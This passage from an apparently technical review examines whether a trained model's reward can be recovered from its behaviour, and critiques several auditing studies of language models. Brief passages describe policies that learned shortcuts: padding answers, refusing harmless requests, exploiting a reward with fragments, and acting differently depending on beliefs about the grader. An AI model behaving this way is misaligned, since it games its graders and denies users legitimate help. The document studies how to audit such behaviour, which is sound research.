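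Other small mistakes can also lead to large errors. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer using any of the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions. In the doorway example, a potential that cancels out exactly at a discount factor of 0.9 no longer does so at 0.89.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious. Suppose the three responses have rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, again with a β of 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 49.6%, 30.1% and 20.3%. With rewards of 0, −0.01 and −0.02, they are 50.3%, 29.9% and 19.7%. The two reward functions rank the responses in opposite orders, but no probability differs by more than 0.7 percentage points. If an observer estimated the first probability from 1,000 sampled responses, the typical error would be about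 1.6 points, enough to hide the difference.

Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward has this problem. Fixing the size of the reward function doesn't solve it, because potential shaping can make up nearly all of that size while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny. The example is less worrying for a policy that training has changed a lot, since reversing the order of the rewards would change its probabilities by much more than the sampling error.

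All these theorems describe the worst case, so a single pair of badly mismatched reward functions breaks a guarantee even if an inference method would rarely choose the wrong one. A method biased towards simple reward functions would probably return "1 for reaching the bin" rather than 18, −19 and −2. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions in advance might avoid some of the negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function.

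Auditors of language models sometimes know that a grader scored only complete responses, which lets them rule out any reward function that gives points to individual tokens along the way. They still can't determine the constant for each prompt, and they still have to assume that training reached the best policy. An error in that assumption is harmless if the policy is too random by the same factor everywhere, which is what a larger β would produce. It isn't harmless for the policy that stopped at probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, because no value of β produces those probabilities from rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

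## Does a recovered reward show that the policy optimises anything?

Suppose someone adds a little random noise to every weight of a language model, without using any grader's scores. The noisy model is probably slightly worse than the original at most tasks. We can still treat the original as the reference policy and calculate, for each response, the log of its probability under the noisy model divided by its probability under the original. If these log-ratios were used as rewards, with β at 1, the best policy under the KL penalty would be the noisy model. The same is true of any policy that gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy, so a recovered reward is no evidence that the policy has a goal.

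If a policy makes no random choices, a reward for doing whatever it does will fit it. Such a reward can fit a bottle cap, the thermostat, a thermostat wired backwards so that it heats only warm rooms, or a lookup table filled in at random. A constant reward fits every policy, because no policy can earn more of it than another. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted this in 2000, in the paper that Skalse and Abate credit with formally introducing inverse reinforcement learning.

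A recovered reward is evidence of a goal only if there is some behaviour it would not fit. A reward for keeping the room near 70°F is more informative than one that fits any behaviour, because it fits the working thermostat but not the backwards one.

### Splitting behaviour into reward and rationality

People often make mistakes in pursuing what they want, so anyone who infers their preferences from their behaviour must also infer how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes, and the observer sees only the resulting policy.

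They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. The rubbish-collecting robot therefore has many possible explanations:

- It wants rubbish in the bin and plans fairly well.
- It wants rubbish on the floor and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve this.
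- It is perfectly rational and gets reward for making exactly the movements it makes.
- It always picks the worst action available, and its reward function penalises exactly the movements it makes.
- It has no preferences and follows a fixed rule.

More recordings of the robot would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what it would do in every situation. Amin and Singh's method of choosing new environments would not help either, because it relies on the agent acting optimally.

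Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the last three explanations on the list, so their programs need never be much longer than the shortest program for any explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a robot competently pursuing a tidy room from one incompetently pursuing a mess.

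The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the program for the right pair of planner and reward function is a single digit. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic steps all have short programs. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but an observer could satisfy this requirement by using one trivial explanation in half of all situations and another in the rest.

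Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of a person is longer than the trivial ones, because a full account of a person's rationality would have to include thousands of details of human psychology. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The full account of a small network might be much simpler. A network might also have no preferences and just follow a fixed rule, as a thermostat arguably does. Armstrong and Mindermann can rule out that explanation for people, who clearly do have preferences, but an auditor who ruled it out for a trained policy would be assuming the very thing the audit is meant to establish.

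Examining how a system reaches its decisions can help identify its goal when its behaviour fits more than one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and trust his confidence. She wants the money if her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%, but she wants to lose if the procedure estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50%. To tell these apart, an observer has to know which quantity in the procedure represents her chance of winning. A neural network's quantities aren't labelled, so researchers must infer what they represent.

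### What added assumptions cost

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the inference is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent takes better actions more often, which rules out the robot that wants a mess and always fails to make one.

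But the assumption can be wrong, and earlier theorems showed that even small mistakes about discounting can ruin the inferred reward. Most methods assume that an agent discounts each further step of delay by the same factor, but Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people don't. They also describe a 2021 study by Chan and others in which wrong assumptions about behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the assumptions improved. In 2019, Rohin Shah and others tried to learn the link between reward and behaviour from data, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

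A method that assumes the policy is a noisy optimiser of some reward also can't test whether the policy has a goal at all. It will find the best reward function for the backwards thermostat, but it can't show that "a switch with crossed wires" would be a better explanation. To show that, the observer needs to compare it with a hypothesis that involves no reward.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up such a comparison. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional errors. The observer calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each hypothesis. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of the CoinRun paper, write the two calculations as

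p_agent(τ) = Σ over reward functions R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over devices d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Here τ is a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions, and each prior measures how plausible a reward function or device was beforehand. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the system is an agent with probability p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

A rough example shows why a trivial reward function doesn't automatically explain behaviour better than a device without a goal. Suppose a system takes 20 steps through a maze of 400 squares to reach one square, and only one step is best at each point. An agent that never errs, and whose goal was equally likely to be any of the 400 squares, would produce this path with a probability of 1 in 400. A device with a random direction stored for each square would have to get 20 choices among four directions right,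 with a probability of about 1 in a trillion. The agent hypothesis therefore makes the path more than two billion times as probable. An observer could add a reward function that rewards only this exact path, but would then have to add one for every other path too. Each would get a tiny share of the prior, and the advantage over devices would disappear.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. Their devices reacted only to the type of cell in front and the last move. The method judged that a system that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device, and that one that went straight to a balloon was about 940 times more likely to be an agent than a device. Even a system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away counted as an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all. Random movement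 fitted both hypotheses badly, and the method gave it an 8% probability of being an agent.

Langosco and colleagues use the comparison to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy must earn little reward in the new environment while p_agent is higher than p_device on average. They checked this on a 20×20 grid with four kinds of scripted behaviour, so they knew the right answers:

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of agent |
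|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The method distinguishes a policy that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues no goal, as the definition requires. But it has not been shown to work on the trained CoinRun networks. Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

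The verdict also depends on which agents and devices the observer allows. When one of Orseau's systems headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the agent hypothesis scored higher only if it allowed goals to change. Otherwise, the device hypothesis scored far higher. The maze agent that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner would raise the same problem. If the observer allows every possible program as a device, some devices will contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device never adds much complexity. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective. They regard the thermostat as borderline because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

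Their AlphaGo example shows what "agent" means here. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves, so it is natural to describe the network as an agent. This supports the claim that the network behaves as if it were maximising reward, but it doesn't show that the network represents winning and acts in order to win.

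### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They take a utility function, find the noisy optimiser of it that best predicts the system's actions, and measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing:

score = highest average, over all levels of noise, of the sum over decisions of [log p(action | noisy optimiser) − log(1 / number of actions)]

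Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The noisy optimiser that best predicts the mouse also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score is the same for a utility function and its negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance, which amounts to assuming that systems don't try to fail.

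If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the method searches a chosen class for the best one. The choice of class is crucial because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if utility can depend directly on a system's own actions. They say we would therefore learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The log-ratio is a reward for that text, so the fact that it predicts the text perfectly isn't evidence that the model optimises anything. Measuring goal-directedness towards some effect of the text, such as whether a program runs or a user changes their mind, could be informative.

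In one test, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding a cliff. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 90%, the score fell towards zero for every utility function in the class, so the method can find that a policy has no apparent goal. In a second test, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four squares in each direction from the corner and scored the optimal policy for each size. The policy's score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. But the best utility function the search found kept a high score, because it rewarded only the nearest goal squares. The utility function that best predicted the policy's behaviour therefore differed from the true reward, even though the policy was optimal for that reward.

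Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They object that if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wanders at random pursues it as well as any other. MacDermott and colleagues can answer this, because they prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the observer must decide which of these goals to include. They also note that the method treats everything outside the agent as a passive environment, so it has trouble with two mice that respond to each other. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, but the fit can still be evidence if the model makes predictions that could turn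 out wrong. For example, swapping the cheese for another piece can test whether the mouse wants that particular piece or any cheese.

### Changing the environment or the system's beliefs

Suppose the electrician replaces the heater with an air conditioner but leaves the thermostat alone. A thermostat optimising the reward for keeping the room near 70°F would now leave the air conditioner off when the room is cold. This thermostat turns it on, as the reward for copying its old switch settings predicts. Observing the thermostat while the heater was in place could not have distinguished the two rewards.

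This is the idea behind a definition by Kenton and others (2023), which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts. Agents are systems that "would adapt their policy" if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour. Habits are relatively insensitive to whether the result is still worth having.

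MacDermott and colleagues give another reason to intervene. Their score covers only the situations a system reaches, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that a true goal should still predict behaviour after the environment changes, while a spurious one may predict it only in familiar conditions. The permeable wall in CoinRun was such a test, and it ruled out "reach the wall" as a description of what the actor pursued.

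Changing a model's beliefs is a stronger test, because the task can stay the same. Højmark and colleagues' models behaved differently when they held opposite beliefs about the grader, which a fixed habit would not explain.

A system that fails to adapt may still have a goal, because it may not have noticed the change or may lack the ability to respond, like the sphere agent that kept following a misleading partner. Interventions also don't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, since a consistently backwards planner would be backwards in the new environment too. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list what experiments need to identify a goal even in principle. The agent must see its whole environment, maximise utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer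 must be free to design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Measurements on language models

Everitt and colleagues tried to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task. If random choice gave a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities gave 18 cm, and its actual tower was 17 cm, the score would be 0.67, because the model gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice.

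They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all now several generations old. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The ranking of models was similar across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of the model.

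However, the score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that training may also have taught the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, so a model with a low score could have been pursuing another goal well. Because the prompt supplies the goal being scored, a high score doesn't show that a model has any goal of its own.

Arghal and colleagues studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved through text-based mazes towards a goal square. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys matter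 in games. An observer who knew only the goal in the prompt would not have predicted these detours.

They also checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right in the maze as the model represented it. They trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from gpt-oss-20b's activations. The probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on the type of maze. This suggests that many errors occurred because the model represented the maze inaccurately, not because it wasn't heading for the goal. But two of the four moves are often equally good in an open maze, so some of the agreement could be chance.

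There is also little evidence that the model uses the map the probe reconstructs. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions the probe used, had no effect. The model's move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either where the model processed the maze or just before it output its move. In the cheese-seeking network that Mini and colleagues studied, by contrast, changing one number was often enough to redirect the agent.

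## How well has reward recovery worked on language models?

Researchers can check a recovered reward only if they know the real one, so they usually choose a reward model, train a language model with it, infer a reward from the trained model's outputs, and compare that with the original reward model. A close match is better evidence than a good fit to behaviour, since almost any policy fits some reward function. But the recovered reward can also match because of how the researchers chose their data, regardless of what the trained model learned.

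### Telling toxic text from non-toxic text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO with a KL penalty to make two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) less toxic. The training reward came from a classifier that scores the toxicity of a text.

They then looked for a reward function that gives non-toxic text from the trained model a higher score than toxic text from the original model, by at least a set margin. The original model turns each text into a list of numbers, h, and the recovered reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

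recovered reward = w · h + b

The method adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model frozen. It penalises a wrongly ordered pair more than it credits a correctly ordered one.

Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards by using them to classify online comments and comparing the classifications with people's labels. The reward recovered from the smaller model matched the labels 84.15% of the time, and the reward from the larger model matched them 88.52% of the time. Both were slightly more accurate than the classifier that had supplied the training reward.

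However, every pair contrasted a toxic text with a non-toxic one, so the analysts had decided in advance that toxicity was the difference to explain. If training had also made the models evasive, this method might not have revealed it. The main experiment may not even have used the models' outputs. Joselowitz and colleagues describe it as learning from "perfect demonstrations", and the 1,500 training sentences appear to be comments that people had already labelled. If so, the method trained an ordinary toxicity classifier on human labels.

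The larger model's behaviour makes this more likely. Before reinforcement learning, it gave toxic continuations to 23.65% of a set of test prompts, and afterwards to 22.16%. Such a small change could hardly have provided enough information to recover a reward that classifies comments with 88.52% accuracy.

Beating the original classifier is also a bad sign, because a perfect copy of the training reward would repeat the mistakes the classifier made during training. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the classifier on only 72.0% of the test comments. On another 14.6%, the recovered reward matched the human label and the classifier did not. A recovered reward from a failed run, which gave every comment a non-toxic score, still agreed with the classifier on 64.2%.

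Some of the disagreement may come only from where the cut-off between toxic and non-toxic lies. The detailed results imply that the larger model's reward rated about 61% of the comments as toxic, compared with about 36% for the classifier. They also imply accuracies of about 75% and 85% for the two recovered rewards, lower than the headline figures.

The true and recovered rewards could differ widely on a single sentence. In one example, a comment told someone to stop changing a Wikipedia page and ended with an insult. Removing the insult raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The smaller model's recovered reward barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.39. The larger model's rose from −8.74 to −2.27, which still counted as toxic.

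### Similar accuracy, different rewards

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these versions classified comments about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some penalised toxic comments heavily, while others mainly gave high rewards to non-toxic ones.

Adding a constant to every score would be harmless, but changing the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matters, because they determine how much a policy should give up in one respect to improve in another. The researchers see the variety as a strength because a practitioner can choose the version that suits the task. That may help in training a new model, but an auditor who picks a version by preference learns nothing about which one describes the model being audited.

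Several of the same researchers later measured the problem directly in *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025). They compared ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a version that concentrates on "failures", the pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They also measured the distance between the recovered and true rewards, ignoring differences in scale and added constants. The distance is 0 if the two rewards are otherwise identical and 2 if they are exact opposites.

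The results for Pythia-410M included these:

| Method | Classification score (F1) | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum-margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Ordinary maximum-entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum-entropy, with failures found from the reward's own uncertainty | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Maximum-entropy, with failures found from the true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

F1 measures classification accuracy from 0 to 1. The method with the best F1 was further from the true reward than either ordinary method, although Patel and colleagues write that it came closest. The method that actually came closest used the correct toxicity labels to find its failures, and an auditor who didn't know what the model had been rewarded for would not have those labels.

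Patel and colleagues also prove that concentrating on failures shrinks the set of reward functions that fit the data. Any added constraint does this, but it may rule out the true reward, and the reward that the method picks can still be further from the true one than before.

### Picking out the trained model's response

The method of Beigi and colleagues does not require the analyst to name the feature in advance. Their original model was a version of Llama-2-7B that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They trained it separately on each of five known reward models, then tried to recover each reward as follows:

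1. Draw one response to a prompt from the trained model and four from the original model.
2. Have a separate network, with 98 million parameters, score all five.
3. Exponentiate the scores and divide each by the total, which gives five probabilities.
4. Adjust the network so that the trained model's response gets a higher probability.

If the network gives all five responses the same score, the trained model's response has a probability of 20%. If that response scores 2 points higher than each of the others, its probability is 65%. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best scores are the log-ratios described earlier, plus a constant for each prompt. The method needs only samples, so an auditor can use it without access to either model's probabilities. Any difference between the two models can affect the score, including differences the auditor had not thought of.

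The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.81 and 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in the results it is the highest of the five correlations. In pairwise comparisons, the recovered and true rewards scored the same response higher 84% to 88% of the time. The researchers used about 50,000 contrasting pairs by default, and with only 5,000 the highest correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

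These figures would be easier to interpret with a control. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour many of the same things, such as relevant and fluent answers, so a reward recovered from one policy might also correlate well with the reward model used to train another. Beigi and colleagues had five policies and five reward models, so they could have compared each recovered reward with the four reward models used to train the other policies, but they report only the matching pairs.

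The undetermined constant for each prompt also makes the result harder to interpret. If the correlations pool responses to many prompts, they partly reflect the arbitrary values the network gave these constants.

### Training a new model on the recovered reward

Another test is to train the original model again, with the recovered reward in place of the true one. If the recovered reward captures what mattered, the new policy should resemble the first trained policy. Beigi and colleagues ran this test and compared the result with two simpler methods:

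| Policy | KL distance from the trained policy | True reward | Win rate against the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, untuned | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the trained policy's responses | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| The trained policy itself | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

GPT-4 compared the two policies' responses, and a win rate of 50% means that it preferred each policy's responses equally often. Across the five reward models, policies trained on the recovered reward won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons, and their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics were within about 0.6 points of the original policies' scores.

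By these measures, the new policy was almost as good as the old one, but not the same. In the table, it recovers 94% of the gain in true reward, but its KL distance from the old policy is still about half the untuned model's. Across the five reward models, this distance ranged from 0.021 to 0.034. Beigi and colleagues interpret these distances as minimal, but they look much larger compared with the 0.046 between the old policy and the untuned model.

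The absolute distances are hard to interpret. If two models' complete responses had a KL divergence of 0.046, the probability of any event could differ between them by at most about 15 percentage points. The untuned model should then have won at least 35% of comparisons, but it won 18.2%. The distances are probably averages per token, which add up over a long response, or else some of them are misprinted. The paper gives the same distance as both 0.021 and 0.21.

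DPO's result weakens the claim that closely matching a trained policy shows the right reward has been found. Beigi and colleagues gave DPO the trained policy's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. DPO came closer to the trained policy than their reward-recovery method did on all three measures, without a separate reward network, so matching the policy doesn't require an explicit account of its reward. They accept that DPO did better, and say their aim was a reward they could break into parts and inspect.

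Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained their models on recovered rewards. The smaller model then gave toxic continuations 6.15% of the time, compared with 6.71% after training on the true reward and 12.38% before either kind of training. For the larger model, the figures were 22.29%, 22.16% and 23.65%. We can learn little from the larger model's results, because training on the true reward had almost no effect for the recovered reward to reproduce. The smaller model's results show that the recovered reward works as a penalty for toxicity, as any reasonable toxicity classifier would.

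### A range of rewards that narrows with data

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated how plausible each of many rewards is, instead of returning just one. They again used a toxicity classifier as the true reward, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of a frozen model's internal numbers, as in the study by Joselowitz and colleagues, but each weight has a range of plausible values.

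The analysis starts with a broad bell curve of plausible values for each weight, centred on zero. It then compares the trained and original models' continuations of the same prompts, assuming the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Weights that make the trained model's continuations preferable become more plausible. Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next.

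The recovered reward scored the trained model's continuation higher than the original model's in 77% of pairs with Llama-3.1-8B and about 75% with Llama-3.2-1B. It would be unreasonable to expect 100%, because the original models' continuations were often harmless too. In a second test, where the true reward model scored helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both models.

Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing of the range as their main evidence that they had reduced the ambiguity about the reward. They measure it with the log-determinant, here the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so a lower number means a narrower range. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 with a single round and −897 with five. Because this model represents text with 2,048 numbers, each of which needs a weight, that drop means the typical uncertainty about each weight fell by only about 16%. The share of pairs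 that the reward put in the right order hardly changed, going from 76.0% to 75.2%, although the reward got better at classifying single texts.

A narrower range need not be closer to the truth. For example, suppose the true grader penalises insults, but the auditor considers only rewards that penalise swear words, and estimates the size of that penalty. In each pair of texts, one has exactly one more swear word than the other, and the trained model wrote the one with fewer swear words 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting penalty is 1.

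After 100 pairs, the auditor can be 95% sure that the penalty lies between about 0.56 and 1.44, and after 10,000 pairs, between 0.96 and 1.04. The auditor is now very certain about the size of the penalty, but the grader never applied one. The recovered reward still predicts 73% of the pairs, as it did at the start, and it would still penalise a friendly text that contains a swear word and miss a polite insult.

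The Bayesian calculation compares only the rewards the auditor has allowed. If the true reward is not among them, more data leads to the allowed reward that best fits these pairs under the assumed link between reward and behaviour. Bou and colleagues allow far more than one weight, but acknowledge that a weighted sum of frozen features may be too simple for complex behaviour. Splitting the data into rounds doesn't help either, because an exact calculation gives the same answer whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches. The narrowing must therefore come from additional data or from approximations in the calculation.

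The narrowing coincided with a practical improvement. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds stayed coherent and became about as non-toxic as one trained on the true reward. The first-round reward had ranked pairs of ordinary texts as accurately as the later ones, so this accuracy did not predict which reward a model could exploit. Exploits are likely to involve unusual text, which such pairs rarely contain.

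### Looking for shortcuts

An auditor would especially like to know whether a model has learned a shortcut, such as padding its answers to please a grader that favours long ones. Bou and colleagues tested for shortcuts by adding irrelevant keywords to some prompts. They then checked which measurements could distinguish the resulting texts from ordinary ones:

| Measurement | Chance of ranking a marked text above an unmarked one |
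|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier's score | about 55–58% |
| Average recovered reward | about 63–71% |
| Uncertainty about the recovered reward | about 86–88% |

A measurement unrelated to the keywords would be right 50% of the time. The uncertainty did much better than that, but its success follows largely from the formula. The method treats the uncertainties of the weights as independent, so the variance of a text's reward is

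variance = Σ (variance of weight i) × (feature i of the text)²

The features are scaled so that an average training text is at zero. A text with unusual features therefore has a high variance, whatever the trained model was rewarded for. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and the text's distance from the training data. They take this as confirmation that the method's uncertainty estimates are reliable, but it also suggests that the distance alone would have detected the keywords almost as well. The toxicity classifier is a weak comparison, because it was not designed to detect irrelevant words.

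The test also put the keywords into the inputs without training a policy to rely on them. So it shows that the method can warn an auditor about unfamiliar text, where the recovered reward is less reliable, but not that it can find a shortcut a policy has learned.

Beigi and colleagues studied policies that had learned shortcuts, including one that wrote needlessly long answers and one that refused harmless requests. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Since the last step of their reward network is a weighted sum, each feature raises or lowers the reward by a definite amount. They flagged a feature if it raised the reward on examples of the bad behaviour, and by far more than usual.

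For the long answers, this identified 22 features, which the researchers sorted into four groups: wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding. The points from the flagged features ranked a randomly chosen bad response above a good one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule based on length. After further training with a penalty on the flagged features, the over-cautious policy refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about as many harmful ones.

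This is the paper's most useful result, because acting on the recovered reward changed the behaviour as intended. But the researchers had already identified the bad behaviour. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind, which Beigi and colleagues list as a limitation for shortcuts that nobody anticipated. They also say the method finds the patterns without anyone specifying what to look for, but this is true only of the details, because the labels already mark long answers or refusals as the problem.

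### Reading the reward from the model's own probabilities

An auditor with access to both models' probabilities could skip the separate network and use the log-ratio itself as the recovered reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared how well these implicit rewards and explicit reward models predict preferences on new data. Explicit reward models compute a score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. The researchers trained both kinds on the same preferences from the same starting models.

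In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the training responses perfectly. The researchers then reworded the responses without changing their meaning. The explicit rewards still ranked them correctly every time, but the implicit rewards did so only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

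The reversal occurs because words compete for probability. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of a response, "Absolutely" may become less likely, which lowers its log-ratio even though it means the same thing. Similarly, making "No" less likely can raise the log-ratio of other ways to disagree. An explicit reward model has no such competition, and raising the score of one response tends to raise the scores of others with similar internal representations.

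Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case, in which every response is a single token and the internal representations stay fixed. The implicit reward then does no better than chance on tokens absent from the training data. The effect was smaller in more realistic tests with six models, and it depended on what had changed:

| Test data, after training on general chat | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
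|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. Results on newer data favour explicit rewards. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle varied preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly. Several explicit reward models of about the same size scored between 62% and 70%, but differences in training data could also explain part of the gap.

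An auditor who sees the low log-ratio of "Absolutely" can correctly conclude that the policy became less likely to say the word, but would be wrong to conclude that the people who supplied the preferences disliked it. The implicit reward can describe the policy's probabilities exactly and still be a poor guide to the preferences behind them. Razin and colleagues trained their implicit rewards directly on preferences, so policies trained with PPO or GRPO may differ, although words compete for probability in those policies too.

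Another of their experiments shows that an implicit reward can favour outputs that the policy never produces. They trained a model on puzzles that involve finding a route through a network of points, visiting each point once and returning to the start. Its log-ratios identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a valid route. Training had raised the probability of valid routes relative to invalid ones, but it was still far too low for any to appear in samples. An auditor who saw only the log-ratios might wrongly conclude that the model could solve the puzzles.

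### Tests close to the training data

Joselowitz, Beigi, Bou and their colleagues all audited models whose training reward they already knew, and mostly tested the recovered reward on the kind of text they had used to infer it. Bou and colleagues also tested the method on helpfulness, but they inferred a new reward for it rather than applying the one for toxicity. Patel and colleagues applied a reward inferred from model outputs to comments written by people, and their best classifier was right about 82% of the time. The task was still to recognise toxic language, and they warn that the reward may not capture the model's other preferences.

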